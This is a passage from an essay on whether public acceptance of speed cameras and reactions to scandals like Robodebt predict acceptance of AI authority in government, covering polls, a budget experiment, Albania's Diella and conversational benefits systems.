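When an automated decision is wrong, the agency that issued it normally has to correct it and refund the driver, whether the fault was in the sensor, the software or the reading of the law. A machine can't pay compensation or be disciplined, so holding it responsible would leave the driver with nobody to claim from.

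Finding out who was to blame is harder. Suppose the second camera wrongly gives the nurse a limit of 20 and then fines her. A company may have sold a faulty sleep monitor, the developers may have given sleep too much weight, the agency may have skipped the tests, or a minister may have ignored a warning. Each can blame the others. Lazar therefore wants a record that traces every decision back through the people who shaped it to someone with the authority to make it. He is particularly concerned that contractors may, without authorisation, change what a law means in practice when they turn it into software.

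No one writes the rule that a learned model applies, which gives people another excuse when the model makes a mistake. But people chose its data and goal, and someone decided to use it on the public. They can answer for those choices even if they could not have predicted the mistake.

Robodebt suggests that understanding an automated system is not enough to hold anyone to account. Its formula was simple enough to check by hand, and a royal commission traced who had known what, but the anti-corruption commission referred nobody to prosecutors.

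## The argument from enforcement to AI in government

People who cite speed cameras or Robodebt in debates about AI usually want to predict how the public would respond to AI making decisions that officials and politicians make now. Optimists point to the drivers who pay their fines, and pessimists point to the families who protested. Both groups rely on several assumptions that they rarely state.

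### The optimistic argument

Written out in full, the argument from traffic cameras runs like this:

1. People accept automated enforcement.
2. What they accept is the authority of the machine.
3. Whatever causes that acceptance would also be present if AI had wider powers.
4. The acceptance would survive a much larger scale and some visible mistakes.
5. So people would accept AI authority in government.

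The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four about a 24 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If any premise is false, people might still come to accept AI authority for some other reason, but their acceptance of cameras would not be good evidence that they will.

There is plenty of evidence that people accept automated enforcement. Most drivers pay their fines, cameras near schools do well in polls, and more people in Ontario opposed the ban on cameras than welcomed it. But cameras have lost most local votes in the United States, and many Toronto drivers kept to the limit only while a camera was there. The premise is true if "accept" means that most people comply and many approve of cameras in places they consider dangerous, but not if it means that most people would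 vote for whatever scheme their city proposed.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people accept the machine's authority. Employees who imagined being dismissed thought an AI was fairer than a manager, and most participants in a Polish experiment gave electric shocks when a robot told them to. But a camera fine depends on a legislature, an agency and the courts as well as the machine.

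Drivers seem to accept the authority of the state and put up with the camera as its instrument. Most would still pay if an officer with a radar gun replaced the camera, but hardly anyone would if the legislature repealed the law and a private owner kept the camera running. Nobody has tested this in an experiment, but these are the likely results.

An optimist could reply that this makes no practical difference, because a legislature that can authorize a camera to enforce the law can also authorize an AI system to decide benefit claims. That is fair, but it changes the argument. People would then accept the AI because of the law behind it, and their acceptance would depend on how much of its own work they think a legislature may delegate.

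### Whether acceptance carries over to wider roles

People tolerate speed cameras, perhaps because the rule is public, engineers can test the measurement, most people can afford the fine, and drivers can avoid it by slowing down. These advantages come from the task of measuring speed, and an AI system that drafted a budget would have none of them.

Other causes of acceptance might carry over from enforcement to wider government roles. People who expect officials to be prejudiced often prefer a machine, whatever the task, and the average dislike of AI in experiments has almost disappeared in recent years. Polls about wider roles test more directly whether people would accept AI in them.

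*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61 per cent thought the same about identifying suspects in a crime. But 60 per cent rejected any role for AI in governing the country. Since 70 and 60 add up to 130, at least about 30 per cent of Americans accept a role for AI in finding benefit fraud but reject any role for it in governing.

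Even the 70 per cent figure does not show support for AI authority. The question was about searching for fraud, and officials can use a risk score to do that while still making every decision themselves. No more than about a third of respondents wanted AI to have a big role in any area the survey covered, so at least about 37 per cent must have wanted it to have only a small role in finding benefit fraud, and a small role could mean sorting files.

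Other surveys seem to show more support for AI government. In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, an international survey run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, 36.6 per cent of 1,103 participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that the figure was nearly 38 per cent in the fourth round, and that participants were more likely to trust their chatbot than their representative. The ninth round had participants from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, which is too few to show what any one electorate thinks.

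The result also seems sensitive to wording. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its year, gives 58 per cent for local elected representatives. The 20-point difference is a reason not to rely heavily on either number, though people may think less of their local council than of their national government.

More importantly, "could make better decisions" is a claim about ability. Someone can believe that a chatbot knows more about tax than their member of parliament and still not want it to set taxes. The same review reports a result much closer to the question of authority: only 28 per cent thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The question was more direct in a 2019 survey for the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain, in which 25 per cent of Europeans were somewhat or totally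 in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. So about a quarter of people say yes when the question is about authority rather than ability.

### An experiment with the EU budget

Unlike polls about AI in general, an experiment can hold a decision fixed and change only who makes it. Starke and Lünich did this in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, with 572 members of a German online panel in April 2019. Everyone read a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the result. One group read that EU politicians had decided, a second that an AI system had decided alone, and a third that an AI system had made proposals that politicians then passed.

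The table compares the two versions with AI with the one in which politicians decided alone. The ratings were on a five-point scale.

| Rating | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens could take part | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| The budget would achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

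All four differences are statistically significant when AI decided alone, but only the first is when politicians had the last word. People were less willing to accept the same budget if an AI had set it alone, and they thought the budget was less likely to work. Starke and Lünich had expected AI to do well on results.

To check that they had understood the text, participants rated how automated the process was. The average ratings out of 5 were 2.11 for politicians alone, 4.16 for the mixed version and 4.52 for AI alone. Participants saw the mixed version as almost fully automated, yet accepted its budget as readily as the politicians' own. This suggests that they objected more to the lack of a final human decision than to the automation. A parliament that approved an AI's proposals without reading them might therefore lose very little public acceptance.

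The differences are small, and the panel consisted of unpaid volunteers, most of whom had a degree. Participants were also judging the AI of 2019. Repeating the study with a current language model might narrow the gap in expected results, because people now have much better reasons to think AI is competent. It would be less likely to change the first row of the table, because a more capable system would not give citizens a greater part in the decision.

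### Scale and mistakes

Camera schemes have continued despite a great increase in scale and occasional wrong fines. This is good support for the premise that acceptance survives scale and error, at least where errors are rare and a photograph can expose them.

A mistake in software is repeated across many cases. Suppose 1,000 officials each decide 500 claims a year, and one of them misreads a rule. That official could make up to 500 wrong decisions, and a colleague who reads the rule correctly may notice. If one program with the same misreading replaces all the officials, it could make up to 500,000 wrong decisions, and every office gets the same answer. There are also enough victims to find each other and interest journalists, as happened with Robodebt.

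The lasting acceptance that optimists hope for could be harmful. Public acceptance of Robodebt partly survived its errors, which helped the unlawful scheme continue. The public would be a better safeguard if it turned against AI officials when they failed than if it tolerated them however badly they performed.

### The pessimistic argument

The argument from the welfare scandals has the same structure:

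1. People rejected the automated systems in Australia and the Netherlands.
2. What they rejected was the authority of a machine.
3. Whatever caused the rejection would also be present in other uses of AI in government.
4. Better design would not overcome it.
5. So people will not tolerate AI authority in government.

The people harmed by the systems rejected them through class actions, complaints and testimony to inquiries. There is less evidence that the wider public did, since many Australians had never heard of Robodebt and the Dutch prime minister stayed in office after the next election. Pessimists can argue that the victims' opinion should count for more because they dealt with the systems. That is reasonable when judging whether the schemes were wrong, but a prediction about what the public will tolerate has to include everyone else.

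It is harder to show that Robodebt recipients and Dutch parents were rejecting a machine. The recipients mostly objected to false demands that they had to disprove, and the parents did not know for years that a model had helped to select them.

Pessimists have a stronger case when they say that the causes would recur. Automation makes it cheap to accuse large numbers of people, and a government short of money will always be tempted to leave them to prove their innocence. More capable AI does not remove this temptation and may increase it, because a system that writes fluent, personal letters can make a weak claim look well researched.

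But a government could use the same AI capability to ask employers for payslips, compare them with each fortnight's claim, and drop the case if the evidence was missing. Whether a government uses AI to gather evidence or to avoid gathering it is a political choice, so we cannot predict from the scandals which choice other governments will make.

Little evidence supports the assumption that people would reject automated systems however well they were designed. The strongest evidence for it is Amsterdam's failure to build a fair welfare model, but the city found the problem in a pilot and stopped, so no scandal followed. The British tax authority repaired its child benefit checks and kept using them, and the inquiry into Robodebt did not ask the government to give up automation. None of this proves that people were content with the improved versions.

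### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included an AI system, Diella, as a virtual minister. He promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". If Diella had begun to award contracts, its use would be the best available test of how people respond to AI authority.

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find services on e-Albania, the government's website. According to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), the presidential decrees of 12 and 15 September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human formally held that responsibility from the start.

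Opposition members of Albania's parliament reacted by banging on their desks and shouting until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reports that the avatar used its speech to answer the charge that the appointment was unconstitutional, pointing out that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". A critic quoted by the German broadcaster DW replied, in effect, that accountability to citizens is what matters and that no algorithm can have it.

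There seems to be no published poll on what Albanians think of Diella. Social Europe's *Albania's AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust* says many of them see the appointment as another empty gesture from a government they distrust. That is one commentator's impression, and an opposition that shouts at Rama's AI minister might well have shouted at a human minister too. A summit in Dubai gave Diella an award for government innovation.

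Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found in February that the system was still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it decided anything. The actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for €1 million. She says she agreed to lend her face and voice to the website's assistant for a year, and nobody told her they would be used for a minister. The government says her claim has no basis.

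A more serious problem is that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews reports that the director and deputy director face charges, that the investigation continues, and that the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. Even so, the case supports a warning in Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that officials who collude with bidders risk leaving evidence, but if they can tamper with the code or training data of a system that nobody is allowed to inspect, they can make it select the company they favour.

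Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees concerning Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, stressing that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that in its full reasoning, published in November, the court described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data. Because Diella is a program and not a person, the rules on who may hold office do not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions.

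Rama won the case, but the court let the decrees stand largely because they gave no power to a machine, contrary to what he had announced. It did not approve an AI minister, and a future decree that let Diella choose winning bids on its own would be hard to reconcile with the court's reasoning.

The government's plans have also become more modest. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the official account of a new centralised purchasing system, Rama says that Diella will gather each company's documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reported on 17 November that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. Diella is still being prepared for this work, and the official account states that people will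 still make the decisions, so "assistant" describes both systems better than "minister" does.

It may be hard to tell whether they help. Rama says that contracts negotiated without competition fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. Diella played no known part in tenders during that period, so a further improvement might just continue the trend.

Other AI politicians have been even less substantial. Kayser-Bril describes a British lawyer who stood for parliament in 2023 as an "AI-powered" candidate and got 99 of about 36,000 votes, and a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who promised to put AI on the ballot and got 327 of about 11,500. These results show little about AI, because unknown independents usually lose badly. Romania's government introduced an AI adviser called Ion in 2023, but its televised conversation with the prime minister turned out to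 be staged. So far, no electorate or cabinet has lived under an AI that held real power, and how one would react is unknown.

Politicians could also use an AI office-holder to avoid blame. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes the joke "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." Albania's decrees make this difficult because they name the prime minister as the person responsible.

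### A camera, a benefits officer and a policy-maker

"AI in government" covers jobs so different that one person could sensibly accept AI in one and reject it in another. Imagine a courier whose hours change every week and who claims a benefit when work is short. An AI camera catches her holding a phone at the wheel. A second AI system reads her payslips and decides how much benefit she will get this fortnight. The amount depends on a rate chosen by a third system, which the legislature has put in charge of welfare policy.

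Suppose she earned $600. The first $100 doesn't affect her benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents, so she loses $250. If the benefits system misreads her payslips and records $900, she loses $400, which is $150 too much. If the policy system raises the rate from 50 to 60 cents, she loses $300, which is $50 more than before.

The photograph can show whether she was holding a phone, and her payslips can show that she earned $600, but no document could prove that 60 cents is the wrong rate. A higher rate saves public money and gives people less reason to take an extra shift. An AI system might forecast both effects better than any ministry, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the extra work against the savings.

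| | AI traffic camera | AI benefits officer | AI policy-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety, though drivers may suspect revenue | Paying what the law allows, though claimants may suspect cuts | Open to dispute, since choosing aims is part of the job |
| Voice | An appeal may be enough | Needed before the decision, because the claimant has much of the evidence | Everyone affected needs a say |
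| Accuracy | The photograph settles most cases | Payslips and the statute settle many | Forecasts can be tested, but priorities cannot |
| Neutrality | Same rule for every car | Errors may fall more on people with irregular work | Every option favours someone |
| Review | An official can check in moments | A caseworker needs time to reopen the evidence | The legislature would have to redo the policy |
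| Authorisation | A statute sets the offence and penalty | A statute can set the criteria | The legislature would be giving away its own job |

The camera does well in nearly every row of the table, and in Queensland an officer still makes the decision. Decades of public reactions are most informative about this role. They are also relevant to the benefits officer, but mainly as a list of what can go wrong, because a claimant needs a hearing far more than a speeding driver does and has more to lose if it is done badly.

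Policy-making differs in kind from enforcement. The democratic objection to rule by experts is strongest here, because an AI policy-maker cannot give people who dislike the rates it sets an equal vote and another chance to change them.

The best reply is that legislatures already delegate some policy to unelected officials. Many central banks set interest rates, for example, and few voters object. But the legislature usually gives the bank a target, such as low inflation, and can question its governor in public and change the law if it dislikes the results. An AI system that set the courier's rate under the same control, to meet a published target, would have a much better claim to authority than one that chose its own aims. It would also be closer to the mixed version in the budget experiment, which participants accepted about as readily as a decision by politicians alone.

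### Systems that listen and give reasons

Most of the evidence from automated enforcement comes from machines that cannot hold a conversation. A language model can, at any hour, ask the courier why her hours changed, accept a photograph of a payslip, and explain in her own language how it reached $250. It could therefore provide a hearing before the decision and reasons specific to the case, which cameras and debt notices do not.

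The ability to question people before deciding would matter most for an AI doing the work of a benefits officer. A model that asked the security guard in the Robodebt case when he had earned his money might have spared him a false debt. The benefit would be smaller for cameras that catch drivers holding phones, because few explanations excuse the offence. An AI that makes policy could talk privately with each citizen, but those conversations would not be a substitute for a vote.

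Such a hearing could give people some control over the result, but it may do less for those who want a sign of their standing. Most Dutch parents claiming further damages preferred a "listening writer" to a faster website. The website only offered a form, so their preference doesn't show that they would reject a machine that could talk.

Listening can also make a decision depend on how well a claimant speaks, and many people like cameras because they rule this out. If two couriers with the same earnings describe their situation differently, a language model may treat the more articulate one better, and claimants will soon share the phrases that work. An agency could test for this by submitting the same facts in many wordings and counting how often the decision changes. It could then use the conversation only to collect evidence and let a fixed rule calculate the benefit, so that claimants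 would still be heard but the amount would not depend on how well they spoke.

Since even empty explanations can raise fairness ratings, a model that can produce a plausible paragraph for any outcome might raise satisfaction while making errors harder to spot. The model's explanation should therefore include the figures and the rule, so that the courier can redo the sum herself.

Research on these systems still relies mostly on imagined cases. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) surveyed Germans in June 2025 using a story set in the near future. In the story, two parties fail to reach an agreement, and a generative AI tool takes over their dispute in court, with no human judge. Reading such a story is very different from losing one's own case before a machine.

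No published trial seems to have compared a conversational AI with an official in real administrative decisions. A useful one would randomly assign benefit claimants to a caseworker, an online form or a language model, with a human appeal open to all of them. Researchers should count the wrong decisions made under each method and how many of them claimants got corrected. Some months later, they should also ask those whose claims failed whether they thought they had been heard.

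Participants in the Global Dialogues strongly preferred AI to human help in understanding issues and making their own informed choices, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. This suggests that a model could also work for the courier, checking the agency's calculations and drafting her appeal. She would get some of the benefits of a capable model without the model having authority over her. However, an agency that had to answer thousands of well-drafted appeals would soon want its own model to handle them.
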